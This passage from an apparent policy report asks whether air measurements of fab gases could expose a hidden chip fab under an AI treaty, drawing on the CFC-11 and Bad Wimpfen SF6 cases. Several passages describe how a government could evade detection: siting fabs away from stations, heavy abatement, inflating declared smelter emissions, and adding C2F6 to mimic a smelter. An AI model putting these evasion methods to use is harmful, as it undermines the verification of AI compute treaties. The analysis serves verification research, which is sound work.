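The most obvious difference is that the CFC-11 emissions were much larger than a fab's. If the extra 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 had come from one point 500 km from a station, the dilution formula used earlier for Fab 8 would give an enhancement of about 80 ppt, compared with 0.16 ppt for Fab 8's CF4. The actual CFC-11 sources covered a wide area, so a typical reading would have been lower than 80 ppt. The uncertainty in the CFC-11 estimate, 3,000 tonnes, is about 330 times what Fab 8 releases.

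A hidden fab would also be too small to notice in the global record. The CFC-11 investigation started because world emissions had risen by about a quarter. World CF4 emissions are around 15,600 tonnes a year, and it would take more than 400 plants like Fab 8 to raise them by a quarter. Analysts would therefore have to search regional data without a global anomaly to prompt them. Uncertainty about atmospheric circulation, which could have halved the 2018 estimate for CFC-11, would be much smaller for CF4 because it lasts so long, but that helps only with the global total.

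New CFC-11 production was also easier to detect because it was banned. Reported production was close to zero, so any sign of more was suspect. Analysts still had to separate new production from the tens of thousands of tonnes a year leaking legally out of old foam, but they could do so because those leaks should have been shrinking. Fab gases have no such baseline, because they are legal to produce and use and the background levels of all four are rising. A few extra tonnes of CF4 from a Chinese province or an American state would look like ordinary growth in the chip or aluminium industry.

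CFC-11 was an unusually clear case even among ozone-depleting gases. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Montreal Protocol exempts gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Emitting one of those gases is therefore not necessarily a violation. An AI treaty would restrict fabs but not the gases they use, so no gas reading would be enough on its own to show a violation.

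The violators were also numerous. When a large share of a province's foam makers are breaking the rules, a map that shows only the province is good enough, because investigators can call a few dozen companies and expect some to confess. Finding a single fab in Shandong and Hebei would mean searching about 345,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Germany. In some respects a fab is easier to find, because it stays in place, runs around the clock and releases its gas where it makes the chips. It also needs a large building, whereas a CFC-11 plant fits behind a seafood workshop. A provincial map could therefore help someone with satellite images find a fab, if the fab's emissions were large enough to appear on the map.

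Chemists had time to investigate the CFC-11 emissions because the makers kept producing it for years. Emissions began to rise in 2013, the first paper came out in 2018, and the map followed a year later. In five years, a chip line starting 500 wafers a month could make up to 1.8 million large chips, before allowing for defects. A deliberate search would be faster, but the regional estimate for CFC-11 also compared averages over four and five years, and a shorter record would have made it more uncertain.

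The detection also depended on where the sources happened to be. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the 2019 team write that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. The foam makers had not chosen their locations to avoid the Gosan station, but a government hiding a fab could look up where the stations are and build away from them.

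That government would also be the violator, which may be the most important difference from the CFC-11 case. The violators there were small private firms. Many seem not to have known that anyone could detect the gas, and none had a reason to treat their exhaust. The Chinese government had signed the protocol and stood to lose little by closing them down. A state behind a covert fab would install the best abatement equipment it could get, and it would not send inspectors to follow up if foreign scientists published a map of the emissions.

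### What carries over

Independent data would be just as valuable. The measurements that located the CFC-11 came from South Korea and Japan, so China could not withhold or alter them, and its consent was not needed to collect them. Chinese scientists could criticise the number of stations but had no rival measurements that showed emissions falling. In a dispute over fab gases, the accused government would probably also attack the uncertainty of the inversion, and several groups would have to show that their results agreed.

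As with CFC-11, atmospheric measurements could trace fab emissions to a group of provinces, but only if the source is large. A cluster of fabs with poor abatement, releasing hundreds of tonnes, might show up on a provincial emissions map, but a single fab the size of Fab 8 would not.

The CFC-11 findings had a diplomatic effect, helped by the protocol's fund for developing countries. UNEP's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* lists a decision that the countries in the protocol adopted on the unexpected emissions. The fund pays for developing countries to comply, and its executive committee discussed China's monitoring and enforcement at length, according to a UNEP statement. A treaty on AI chips might have no similar source of pressure. China also announced its own network for monitoring ozone-depleting gases, and construction of the stations began in 2021, according to slides from FECO, the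 environment ministry's foreign cooperation centre.

All this pressure fell on the only country that researchers could identify from the map. The measurements trace the rest of the rise only to areas such as western and tropical Asia, which contain dozens of countries, so nobody could ask any one of them to search its factories on that evidence.

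## Single factories identified from measurements of the air

Air measurements can identify a single factory if the stations are close enough. In southern Germany, they revealed that a chemical plant was apparently releasing about 30 tonnes of SF6 a year while reporting 56 kg. That is about three times Fab 8's CF4 emissions by weight, so this case is much closer to detecting a hidden fab than the CFC-11 case is. But the plant was already known, as were the Dutch and American plants that researchers and campaigners have measured from closer range.

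### An SF6 plant near Heilbronn

In 2020, scientists at Goethe University Frankfurt noticed unusual SF6 readings at the Taunus Observatory, according to Industry Decarbonization's *Super-Emitter of the most Damaging Greenhouse Gas found in Germany*. The station recorded the highest concentrations of any European station in the AGAGE network. Andreas Engel, who leads the group, says in Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* (2025) that this was puzzling, especially because the highest values came with southerly winds. Air samples from Karlsruhe contained even more SF6. Stations in the north, east and far south of Germany rarely recorded such spikes, so the readings suggested a source in the south-west even before anyone ran an inversion.

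Germany's official figures gave no reason to look there. The national inventory attributed most of the country's SF6 emissions, 68 per cent in 2022, to the disposal of old soundproof windows, which manufacturers once filled with the gas. Those emissions should be spread across the country, with somewhat more around large cities. The reported national total for 2020, 132 tonnes, was also consistent with the 112 ± 26 tonnes estimated from air measurements. The totals probably agreed because the inventory overestimated emissions from windows and underestimated those from something else.

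For *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Katharina Meixner, Engel and colleagues combined measurements taken at 22 European stations between 2020 and 2023. Some instruments took a reading every 20 minutes, while many stations only filled flasks for later analysis. The team used the NAME transport model with the InTEM inversion system and started from a flat prior, so nothing in the calculation favoured the south-west. They ran the inversion for each three-month period and repeated it 24 times, leaving out a tenth of the measurements each time.

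A hotspot appeared in the south-west every year. The team estimated its emissions using a box around it, about 130 km on each side, and compared them with estimates from Flexinvert+, the inversion system that Vojta and colleagues had used for Europe. The Flexinvert+ estimates cover the years up to 2021 and use a slightly different box. The table shows tonnes of SF6 a year, with uncertainties of two standard deviations.

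| Year | South-west box, InTEM | South-west box, Flexinvert+ |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 59 ± 16 | 28 ± 9 |
| 2021 | 35 ± 13 | 17 ± 5 |
| 2022 | 32 ± 12 | – |
| 2023 | 29 ± 11 | – |

By InTEM's estimate, the box accounted for about half of Germany's emissions in 2020 and a third in 2023, when the national total was 89 ± 15 tonnes.

The two systems agree on the location but not on the amount. Flexinvert+ attributed about half as much gas to the box, and the two ranges for 2020 don't overlap. It used different weather data, a different prior and only three German stations, none of them Taunus or Karlsruhe. Its agreement on the location is more convincing because the two stations with the most polluted air had no influence on its map. InTEM's amount is the better estimate because InTEM had the closest stations. If anything, that amount may be too low, since InTEM's emissions reproduced only 45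 per cent of the pollution events at Taunus and fell well short of the highest peaks.

Meixner and colleagues also ran InTEM without Taunus and Karlsruhe, and then without any German station. The hotspot still appeared both times, though its position was less accurate and the total varied more. This matters for a treaty because a government hiding a fab could refuse to host stations or share their data. In a country the size of Germany, foreign stations alone might still reveal a source this large.

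### How close this comes to detecting a fab

Without abatement, Fab 8 would release nearly as much gas as the German SF6 plant. With its current abatement, it would be considerably harder to detect than that plant. By the dilution formula, the German plant's 30 tonnes of SF6 is about seven times the detection limit at 100 km, while Fab 8's 9.1 tonnes of CF4 is about twice the limit.

The map's uncertainty is a bigger obstacle. Even in the best year it was ± 11 tonnes for the south-west box, which is more than Fab 8 emits. If a CF4 inversion had the same uncertainty, it could not distinguish the emissions of a fab like that from zero.

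The German source also stood out because Germany emits so little SF6. By contrast, most annual estimates from Gosan put China's CF4 emissions above 4,000 tonnes, so a source there emitting 30 tonnes a year would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

The map did not pinpoint a factory either. The box covers about 16,600 square kilometres, a twentieth of the area of Shandong and Hebei, where the CFC-11 came from, but still larger than Connecticut. InTEM's cells are smaller, about 25 km across. Multiplying the highest emission density on the 2020 map by the area of one cell gives about 15 tonnes, only a quarter of the total for the box. Other sources may account for some of the rest, but an inversion also tends to spread a single plant's emissions over neighbouring cells.

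### From the map to the factory

Meixner and colleagues narrowed the search by combining the atmospheric data with the fact that the only factory in Europe known to produce and recycle SF6 was inside the box. They did not name the factory, but it belongs to the Belgian chemical company Solvay and is in Bad Wimpfen, near Heilbronn. In early December 2025, the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster ZDF named it as the likely source.

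Industry Decarbonization found that Solvay had reported emissions of exactly 60 kg from the plant for most years from 2014 to 2022. Solvay noted that it had measured the first value and calculated the later ones. It reported 56 kg for 2023 and 310 kg for 2024. The estimate from air measurements is about 500 times the 2023 figure.

Solvay had also presented the site as a success. Its slides, *SF6 Emission Reduction at the point of production* (2014), describe an "impressive trend" in emissions at Bad Wimpfen and show equipment for taking samples without releasing gas. Careful handling at one point in a plant does not prevent leaks elsewhere, and a calculated figure won't reveal them. A declared fab that bases its reports on default factors could miss leaks in the same way.

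The environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg, where the plant is located, at first said that the analysis could not conclusively attribute the emissions to one facility, according to Particle.news' *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn*. Given only the map, that was a fair objection. Solvay did not confirm a leak. It said in a statement that it had taken "all necessary, scientifically based measures" to assess and monitor the situation, according to osna.fm's *Suspected Leak of Powerful Greenhouse Gas Detected in Southern Germany*.

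Checks at the site found SF6 releases that the authorities had not known about, which largely settled the question. The regional president, Susanne Bay, then said in a statement published by the ministry that it was "almost beyond doubt" that the site had released far more than it reported. She based this on consultations with Solvay, the Frankfurt researchers and an independent testing institute. Neighbouring Hesse's environment ministry had reached a similar view, according to an open letter from the environmental group Umweltinstitut München, *Massive Schwefelhexafluorid-Emissionen aus Bad Wimpfen gefährden das Klima* (2025).

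The gas was escaping at many points in the plant, so there was no single leak to close. The state ordered Solvay to bring emissions below a limit. Solvay challenged the orders in court but also replaced valves, checked for leaks and adjusted its processes, as reported in Particle.news' *Solvay Faces Criminal Complaint as Regulators Enforce SF6 Orders at Bad Wimpfen*. By September 2025, emissions had fallen by 86 per cent, according to the ministry, but were still above the limit.

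If that reduction started from 30 tonnes a year, about 4 tonnes a year remained, still some 75 times what Solvay reported for 2023. But the dilution formula gives a detection limit of just over 5 tonnes a year for SF6 at the Taunus Observatory, about 125 km away. A single reading there on an ordinary day would therefore no longer detect a plant that had been obvious for years. Calm nights or averaging many readings might reveal it, but even imperfect abatement can make a plant much harder to find.

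### A slow response, even with access

The Frankfurt researchers warned the authorities in 2023, more than two years before the public learned of the case. The researchers, the company and the environment ministries of both states then met several times. Thekla Walker, Baden-Württemberg's environment minister, later said that going public without validated proof would have been legally risky and that specialists who could measure on site were hard to get. She also accepted that officials should have moved faster, according to Particle.news' *Stuttgart Prosecutors Open Probe Into Suspected SF6 Emissions From Bad Wimpfen Plant*.

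In January 2026, a committee of the state parliament held a special session on the case and invited Engel to give evidence. The agenda, Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *41. Sitzung des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klima und Energiewirtschaft* (2026), includes a motion accusing the ministry of staying silent for months. Prosecutors in Stuttgart began examining suspected air pollution by unknown persons. Clean Energy Wire's *NGO demands clarity on major industrial greenhouse gas source in southern Germany* reports that the campaign group Environmental Action Germany sued Solvay.

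According to the ministry, the state could not close the plant because German law lets it revoke a permit only for an immediate danger to health or a significant immediate danger to the environment, and the harm from a greenhouse gas is long-term. Particle.news reports that the state and Solvay instead agreed on a five-month test operation until mid-May 2026, with frequent measurements, limits on starting up and shutting down the plant, and possible penalties of up to €100,000. Early readings showed lower emissions, but the plant did not meet the limit under all conditions. Writing for Umweltinstitut München in September, Spiegelsberger (2026) said in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay* that the state had acted but the leaks were still not completely closed.

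All this happened in a country where officials could enter the plant, talk to its managers and bring in a testing institute. An AI treaty could give inspectors stronger powers and shorter deadlines, but they would face a government that denied having a fab, and they would not know which site to inspect.

### A tracer gas beside a Dutch factory

The German estimates relied on a weather model to calculate how much the SF6 was diluted on its way to the stations. In the Netherlands, Rust, Vollmer and colleagues (2024) measured the dilution directly for *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions*. They released a known amount of another gas beside a fluoropolymer plant, then measured both that gas and the plant's HFC-23 at the Cabauw tower, more than 20 km away.

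The plant emitted HFC-23, a by-product of making the raw material for polymers such as Teflon. The researchers released HFC-161 as the tracer. Ordinary air contains almost none of it, so nearly all the HFC-161 in the plume came from their release. It breaks down over months, so the loss during a journey of a few hours is negligible.

Two gases released from nearly the same place travel in the same air. Wind and turbulence dilute them equally, so the ratio between them stays the same even though both concentrations fall. The plant's emission rate is then:

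E = T × (ΔP / ΔT) × (Mₚ / Mₜ)

- E is the plant's emission rate.
- T is the rate at which the researchers release the tracer.
- ΔP and ΔT are the enhancements of the plant's gas and the tracer at the tower, in ppt.
- Mₚ and Mₜ are the molecular weights of the two gases, which convert a ratio of molecules into a ratio of masses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researchers release 1 kg of HFC-161 an hour, and the tower measures 5 ppt of it together with 1 ppt of extra HFC-23. The molecular weights are 48 for HFC-161 and 70 for HFC-23. The plant is then emitting 1 × (1 / 5) × (70 / 48) = 0.29 kg of HFC-23 an hour, or about 2.6 tonnes a year if that rate continues. If a deeper mixing layer halved both enhancements, to 2.5 and 0.5 ppt, the result would be the same. The researchers do not need to know the wind speed, plume width or mixing height to calculate the emissions.

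The estimate assumes that the extra HFC-23 comes from the plant. If another factory upwind added 1 ppt, the estimate would double to 5.1 tonnes. Analysts can reduce this error by plotting the two gases against each other as the plume drifts across the tower. A distant source adds roughly the same amount to every sample, which shifts the line on the plot but doesn't change its slope, so the slope gives the ratio ΔP / ΔT for the plant alone.

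The tracer method also measures emissions only while researchers are releasing the tracer. A plant that leaks mainly during start-ups could appear to emit little if none occurred during the campaign, and an operator who knew the dates could take extra care. The Dutch result was encouraging for the industry because the plant's abatement equipment was keeping most of its HFC-23 out of the air, but it does not show that the equipment works equally well all year.

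For an AI treaty, the method would be most useful at declared fabs. Fab 8 could be releasing about 3.6 to 19 tonnes of CF4 a year, depending on how its abatement equipment performs. At a tower 25 km away, the dilution formula gives an enhancement of 1.2 ppt for the low figure and 6.5 ppt for the high one. Both are well above the Medusa's threshold of 0.4 ppt, so a few days of tracer releases in a favourable wind could show which figure is more accurate. Inspectors could then check declared emissions without relying on default factors.

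However, a tracer can't lower the detection limit for CF4. If Fab 8 destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4, researchers at the same tower could still measure the tracer but would struggle to detect any CF4 to compare with it. They also have to know where the plant is, because the tracer must be released beside it.

The researchers planned to use the method next in Seoul, which would be a harder test because a large city has many sources of fluorinated gases. Separating one source from the rest would depend much more on the slope. The area is also more relevant to chips, because several large Samsung and SK Hynix fabs lie within about 60 km of the city. A campaign that included CF4 and NF3 could directly measure how much gas some of the world's largest fabs release, which the East Asian maps do not do.

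### Infrared measurements at the fence

Close to a factory, the gas is concentrated enough for a much simpler instrument to detect. In 2023 the Environmental Investigation Agency published infrared measurements from the fence lines of fluorochemical plants in the United States. It detected fluorinated gases drifting off the sites.

The method detects these gases by their absorption of infrared light, the same property that makes them warm the climate. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, which depend on how its bonds vibrate, so the pattern of missing wavelengths identifies it. The amount of light missing depends on how many molecules lie along the light's path, so a long path through thin gas can give the same signal as a short path through dense gas. An instrument can give a result within minutes, and an operator can move it along the fence to see where the signal is strongest and which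 buildings lie upwind.

An infrared reading gives a concentration. Converting it into tonnes a year requires the wind speed and the size of the plume, which are hard to judge near large buildings because the air swirls around them. Measurements taken over a few hours at the fence are also a poor guide to annual emissions. These weaknesses matter less for finding a fab, because an inspector mainly wants to know whether the gas is there.

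The table uses the dilution formula to give a rough estimate of the concentration of a fab's emissions 500 metres away. It assumes a wind of 5 metres a second and a plume 100 metres wide, mixed up to a height of 50 metres.

| Fab | CF4 released (tonnes a year) | Enhancement at 500 m (ppt) |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 8 as reported | 9.1 | 3,200 |
| Fab 8 with 99% of CF4 destroyed | 0.25 | 90 |
| 500 wafers a month, 99% destroyed | 0.005 | 2 |

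Field infrared instruments generally need about 1,000 ppt or more of a gas over a path of this length, so they might detect Fab 8 as it runs today but not the two fabs with better abatement. A Medusa could detect CF4 from all three in a canister of the same air taken to a laboratory. Even the smallest enhancement would be more than four times the threshold. These estimates could easily be off by a factor of several, because gas from a roof stack may pass over a person on the ground. But they suggest that abatement good enough to hide a fab from a station 100 km away would often fail to hide it from a canister filled at the fence.

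### When the factory is not on any list

Only the German measurements began without a particular factory as their target. They didn't require the consent of Solvay or the state of Baden-Württemberg. To identify the source from their map, the researchers needed to know only that Europe had one SF6 factory. If a hidden fab had released 30 tonnes of CF4 a year from the same spot, the map might have shown a similar patch, but no public record would have linked the patch to the fab. Inspectors would have had to consider every large industrial building in 16,600 square kilometres.

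The Dutch and American methods could not have continued the search from that point, because both start from a known factory. A fence-line measurement does not need the operator's consent if there is a public road nearby, so it is useful for checking a building already identified by informants or in satellite images. Without such a lead, someone would have to carry the instrument past one industrial site after another, and the country's government might arrest them for it.

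A published map would also warn the operator. Solvay cut most of its emissions while the authorities were still investigating. A government that saw a hotspot over its own hidden fab could improve the abatement or pause production, and the hotspot might fade before inspectors arrived. The earlier readings would still be evidence of a source there, but the treaty body would do better to keep its maps confidential until inspectors had visited.

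## Telling an undeclared fab apart from declared fabs and other sources

Air measurements could not separate one undeclared fab from the other sources in a large industrial country. The best estimate of China's CF4 emissions is uncertain by about 600 tonnes a year, or 66 times what Fab 8 releases, and the country's official reports cover less than half of the emissions that chemists measure. The ratio of gases that researchers use to tell chipmaking from aluminium smelting would also make Fab 8 look like a smelter. A fab would be easier to identify in a region with no smelters or other electronics plants, but only if that region had monitoring stations.

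### Regional emissions

NF3 emissions from China and Taiwan grew from 930 ± 150 tonnes in 2015 to 1,530 ± 200 tonnes in 2021, according to *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions*, which uses data from eight AGAGE stations. South Korea's grew from 380 ± 70 to 650 ± 100 tonnes. Weng and colleagues, who used stations inside China, estimated 1,410 tonnes for 2021 (range 1,280 to 1,550).

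NF3 emissions have grown even faster in the south-east of the country. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Emissions of Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Southeastern China* that they rose there by about 40 per cent a year and reached 940 tonnes in 2023, with a range of 690 to 1,250. At that rate, yearly emissions rose by about 270 tonnes between 2022 and 2023, roughly 800 times what Fab 8 emits in a year. An analyst looking for an undeclared fab would need to know how much of that growth came from declared factories.

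The totals for the other gases are larger. An and colleagues estimate that China's CF4 emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 (7,700 to 8,900) in 2021, and its C2F6 emissions from 740 tonnes in 2011 to 1,320 (1,240 to 1,400) in 2021. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024) found in *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations* that SF6 emissions rose from 2,600 tonnes in 2011 to 5,100 (4,800 to 5,400) in 2021.

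China's CF4 emissions may have risen further since then. Püschel and colleagues estimate an average of 8,300 ± 800 tonnes a year for 2018 to 2023, but they had few measurements from East Asia for the last two years. They also cite estimates from the International Aluminium Institute, an industry body, that CF4 emissions from Chinese smelters nearly doubled from 3,500 tonnes in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023. Their own results don't show this increase, and they suggest checking again when newer measurements are available.

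### What else releases these gases

The table below combines the world shares from Püschel and colleagues with an inventory of Chinese industry from *Projected increases in emissions of high global warming potential fluorinated gases* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The entries for some of the smaller sources come from *Quantifying aluminum and semiconductor industry perfluorocarbon emissions from atmospheric measurements* (Kim, Fraser and colleagues, 2014).

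| Gas | Main source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| CF4 | Aluminium smelters (about 81% worldwide) | Rare-earth smelters; chip, display and solar-cell factories; plants that make SF6 or the refrigerant HCFC-22 |
| C2F6 | Electronics factories and aluminium smelters, in roughly equal shares | Rare-earth smelters; some refrigerants |
| NF3 | Chip factories | Display and solar-cell factories; plants that make NF3 |
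| SF6 | Electrical switchgear | Medical use; magnesium production; chip factories; plants that make SF6 |

Aluminium smelters release CF4 and C2F6 by accident. A smelter dissolves alumina in a bath of molten fluoride salts and passes a current through it from carbon anodes. If the alumina runs low, the voltage jumps and fluorine from the bath combines with carbon from the anode to form these gases. Smelting rare-earth metals produces them in a similar way.

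One large smelter can release more CF4 than several fabs. Kim and colleagues quote an industry survey that put Chinese smelters' emissions of the two gases at 0.69 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of aluminium, a figure they think is too low. Even at that rate, a smelter making 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year would release about 45 tonnes of CF4, five times as much as Fab 8. If the smelter's emissions changed by a fifth from one year to the next, the difference would equal Fab 8's entire release.

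NF3 looks like a better tracer because smelters don't emit it and it has no known natural source. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023) notes that chemists detected none in air stored before 1975, when industry had barely begun to use it. A plume of NF3 is good evidence of an electronics or gas plant, but it could come from a factory that makes television screens rather than chips.

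The map by Weng and colleagues shows high NF3 emissions in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Chinese companies make NF3 in northern China, and leaks from their plants could account for some of the gas. An inspector who compared the map only with a list of declared fabs might therefore wrongly suspect hidden fabs in these provinces. The inspector would also need a list of gas producers, display factories and solar-cell factories.

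An and colleagues found that the provinces that generated and consumed the most power also emitted the most SF6, with a correlation of 0.83. They found no significant correlation between SF6 emissions and magnesium production. Fab 8 releases only about 5 kg of SF6 a year, so a fab like it would not visibly change this pattern.

### Subtracting declared emissions from observed ones

A treaty body could add up the emissions that every known source declares and subtract them from the measured total. The test would find an extra source, e, if:

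e > k × √(σₒ² + σ_d²)

- σₒ is the uncertainty of the observed total, as one standard deviation.
- σ_d is the uncertainty of the declared total.
- k sets how cautious the test is.

With k = 2 and errors that follow a bell curve, an honest country would fail the test about once in 44 tries. A body that tested four gases each year in each of mainland China's 31 provinces and regions would therefore get about three false alarms a year. The test would also miss half of all sources that are exactly as large as the threshold, though it would catch 98 per cent of sources twice that size.

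The next table shows the thresholds for k = 2, assuming every declaration is perfect (σ_d = 0). The last two columns compare them with Fab 8's reported release and its estimated release without abatement.

| Region and gas | Observed (tonnes a year) | Threshold (tonnes a year) | Number of Fab 8s, as reported | Number of Fab 8s, no abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Taiwan, NF3, 2021 | 1,530 ± 200 | 400 | 1,200 | 67 |
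| South Korea, NF3, 2021 | 650 ± 100 | 200 | 590 | 33 |
| China, CF4, 2021 | 8,300 ± 600 | 1,200 | 130 | 48 |
| China, C2F6, 2021 | 1,320 ± 80 | 160 | 2,000 | 80 |
| China, SF6, 2021 | 5,100 ± 300 | 600 | 125,000 | 8,600 |
| United States, CF4, 2018–2023 | 370 ± 160 | 320 | 35 | 13 |

CF4 is the best of the four gases for this test, but no single fab of a plausible size would emit enough to reach the threshold. A fab making 50,000 wafers a month with no abatement would release about 48 tonnes of CF4 a year, or 4 per cent of the threshold for China.

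The published uncertainties are probably also too small. For South Korea's NF3 emissions in 2015, the inversion by Arnold and colleagues gave 600 ± 70 tonnes, while *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* gives 380 ± 70. They differ by 220 tonnes, which is 2.2 times the combined uncertainty. If South Korea had declared one of these figures and the other had been the measurement, it would have failed the test even if it had hidden nothing.

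Estimates of China's CF4 emissions also differ by more than their stated uncertainty. An and colleagues' figures differ from those of earlier studies by about 24 per cent on average, although their stated uncertainty for 2021 is about 7 per cent. Most of their stations took only weekly flask samples, and the measurement error for CF4 in a flask was about 1 per cent, or roughly 0.9 ppt. Fab 8 would add slightly less than that to the air 100 km away.

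Looking for a sudden change would cancel out errors that stay the same from year to year, but China's CF4 estimates also jump for no clear reason. Püschel and colleagues point out that three separate sets of estimates show a fall of about 20 per cent in 2019, when the country's aluminium production fell by only 4 per cent. They cannot rule out that the fall is partly an artefact of the calculations. If an error can add or remove more than a thousand tonnes in a year, a change of ten tonnes cannot be distinguished from error.

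### How far declarations fall short

Existing declarations are much less complete than the table assumes. China's official reports to the United Nations climate convention covered only 34 to 41 per cent of the CF4 that An and colleagues observed in the same years, and 23 to 28 per cent of the C2F6. If the CF4 share was the same in 2021, about 5,000 tonnes went unreported that year, equal to the emissions of more than 500 plants like Fab 8.

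Poor accounting explains most of this gap. Guo and colleagues built their own inventory from data on what Chinese industry produced and used. An and colleagues found that its 2019 figures were only about 6 per cent below their measurements for CF4 and 18 per cent below for C2F6. An inspector who treated the shortfall in the official figures as evidence of secret factories would therefore have been wrong. But 6 per cent of China's CF4 emissions is still hundreds of tonnes, so the gap left by even a careful inventory could easily include a fab's emissions.

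The inventory's uncertainty would also raise the threshold. Guo and colleagues put China's 2019 NF3 emissions at the equivalent of about 1,700 ± 700 tonnes of the gas. If the 700 is one standard deviation, the test could find only a source larger than about 1,460 tonnes a year, almost as much as China and Taiwan emitted in 2021. If it is two standard deviations, the threshold would still be about 800 tonnes.

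There are few official NF3 figures to subtract. Guo and colleagues note that China's reports up to 2014 covered SF6, CF4 and C2F6. Of China, South Korea and Japan, only Japan submits annual NF3 figures to the climate convention, and those are lower than the estimates from air measurements.

Countries with stricter reporting rules also make mistakes. Inside Climate News' *US Emissions of the World's Most Potent Greenhouse Gas* describes a study that put American SF6 emissions 56 per cent above the EPA's estimate. The American figures for CF4 and C2F6 are better, and Püschel and colleagues found that they matched measurements more closely than those of any other high-emission region.

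Even a perfect match between reported and measured totals would not rule out a hidden source. Germany's reported SF6 emissions agreed with the measured total even though a plant near Heilbronn apparently released about 500 times what it declared. The German Environment Agency suggests that the reported figures may put emissions in the wrong places, particularly if they leave out individual plants (Umweltbundesamt, 2026).

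A government could create such a match on purpose by overstating its declared emissions. Overstating China's CF4 emissions by 0.1 per cent would be enough to hide a fab like Fab 8. The government could spread the extra tonnes over dozens of smelters and attribute them to a few more voltage jumps than usual at each one. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check the emissions of declared plants, including smelters that an AI treaty would otherwise have no reason to cover.

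Errors in the estimated emissions of declared fabs would also make an undeclared fab harder to detect. Fab 8's true CF4 release, for example, could be from about 3.6 to 19 tonnes a year. Suppose a region has ten declared fabs like it, each releasing 9 ± 5 tonnes a year. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the smallest extra release the test could detect would be 32 tonnes a year, even with perfect air measurements. But fabs that use the same default factors are likely to be wrong in the same direction, which would raise that threshold to 100 tonnes. Measuring a few declared fabs with tracer gases, as researchers did at the Dutch chemical plant, would help correct a shared error.

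Better reporting would also require details of emissions accounting that, as Kim and colleagues note, chipmakers generally treat as trade secrets. An AI treaty could require fabs to share these details with inspectors, but it would also need similar data from display and solar-cell factories, whose products it would not restrict.

### The ratio of C2F6 to CF4

If two sources emit the same gases in different proportions, the mixture in a plume can show which source it came from. Kim and colleagues measured the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 in air from places where nearly all the emissions came from one industry. They used plumes from two Australian aluminium smelters, recorded by stations in Tasmania and Victoria between 2004 and 2010, and, for chips, plumes that reached Gosan from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan between 2008 and 2010.

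The smelter plumes contained 0.067 molecules of C2F6 for each molecule of CF4, and the plumes from the chipmaking countries contained 0.255. A C2F6 molecule weighs 1.57 times as much as a CF4 molecule, so the mass ratios are 0.10 and 0.40. An and colleagues similarly attribute a mass ratio below 0.1 to smelting and one above 0.4 to chip and display manufacturing.

Kim and colleagues used the two ratios to divide total emissions between the industries. If E₁ is the total CF4 and E₂ the total C2F6, the amount of CF4 from electronics is:

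S = (E₂ − 0.10 × E₁) / (0.40 − 0.10)

For China in 2021, this gives (1,320 − 830) / 0.30, or about 1,600 tonnes of CF4 from electronics and 6,700 from smelting. But the ratio for electronics, 0.40, is uncertain by 0.19. The electronics estimate would be 1,000 tonnes with a ratio of 0.59 and nearly 4,500 with 0.21.

Fab 8 doesn't fit the rule. GlobalFoundries reported 0.082 tonnes of C2F6 and 9.09 tonnes of CF4 for 2024, a mass ratio of 0.009. An analyst who applied the rule to the fab's plume would attribute it to a smelter.

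The main reason is that chipmakers have changed how they clean their machines. Many fabs used to clean with C2F6, and much of it escaped. Fab 8 now cleans with NF3, which releases no C2F6 but makes CF4 as a by-product. By the estimates given earlier, the fab would release about 2 tonnes of C2F6 and 25 tonnes of CF4 without abatement, a C2F6-to-CF4 ratio of 0.08. Abatement lowers the ratio further because it destroys C2F6 much more easily than CF4.

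The exact ratio is uncertain because the figures are based on default factors. But it would be far below 0.1 whether the fab released 3.6 tonnes of CF4 (a ratio of 0.02) or 19 tonnes (0.004).

Measurements from South Korea support this explanation. Püschel and colleagues found that the country's ratio fell from 0.41 in 2006–2011 to 0.05 in 2018–2023, although it has no active aluminium smelters. They suggest that its electronics industry phased out C2F6 while continuing to use CF4. For the later period, the formula gives South Korean chipmakers an impossible negative share of the country's CF4 emissions.

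| Source | Period | C2F6/CF4 by mass |
|---|---|---|
| Two Australian smelters | 2004–2010 | 0.10 |
| Chinese smelters, industry estimate | 2019 | 0.05 |
| Chinese smelters, industry estimate | 2023 | 0.03 |
| Japan | 2018–2023 | 0.6 |
| Eastern China, all sources | 2012–2021 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan | 2018–2023 | 0.23 |
| South Korea | 2018–2023 | 0.05 |
| Fab 8, as reported | 2024 | 0.009 |

Japan still fits the old rule, and Taiwan's ratio falls between those of the two industries. Some smelters break the rule in the other direction. Püschel and colleagues found ratios above 0.25 around smelters in Romania and Slovenia. If many modern fabs emit as little C2F6 as Fab 8, some of the CF4 attributed to smelters in global estimates comes from chip production.

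Analysts could replace the rule with one that treats an extremely low ratio as a sign of a modern fab. Fab 8's ratio is about a tenth of the Australian smelters' ratio and about a third of the industry estimate for Chinese smelters in 2023, but a station would have to measure very small amounts of C2F6 to see either difference. A smelter plume with as much CF4 as Fab 8's at 100 km would contain about 0.05 ppt of C2F6, well below the 0.16 ppt that one reading can detect. The station would have to be within about 30 km of the fab to tell it from an Australian smelter in one reading, and within about 10 km to tell it from a Chinese one.

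An operator could also imitate a smelter by releasing an extra 0.8 tonnes of C2F6 a year, which would raise Fab 8's ratio to 0.10. This would cost little compared with the fab, and it would make the new rule useless against anyone who knew about it.

### NF3, coolants and rare etching gases

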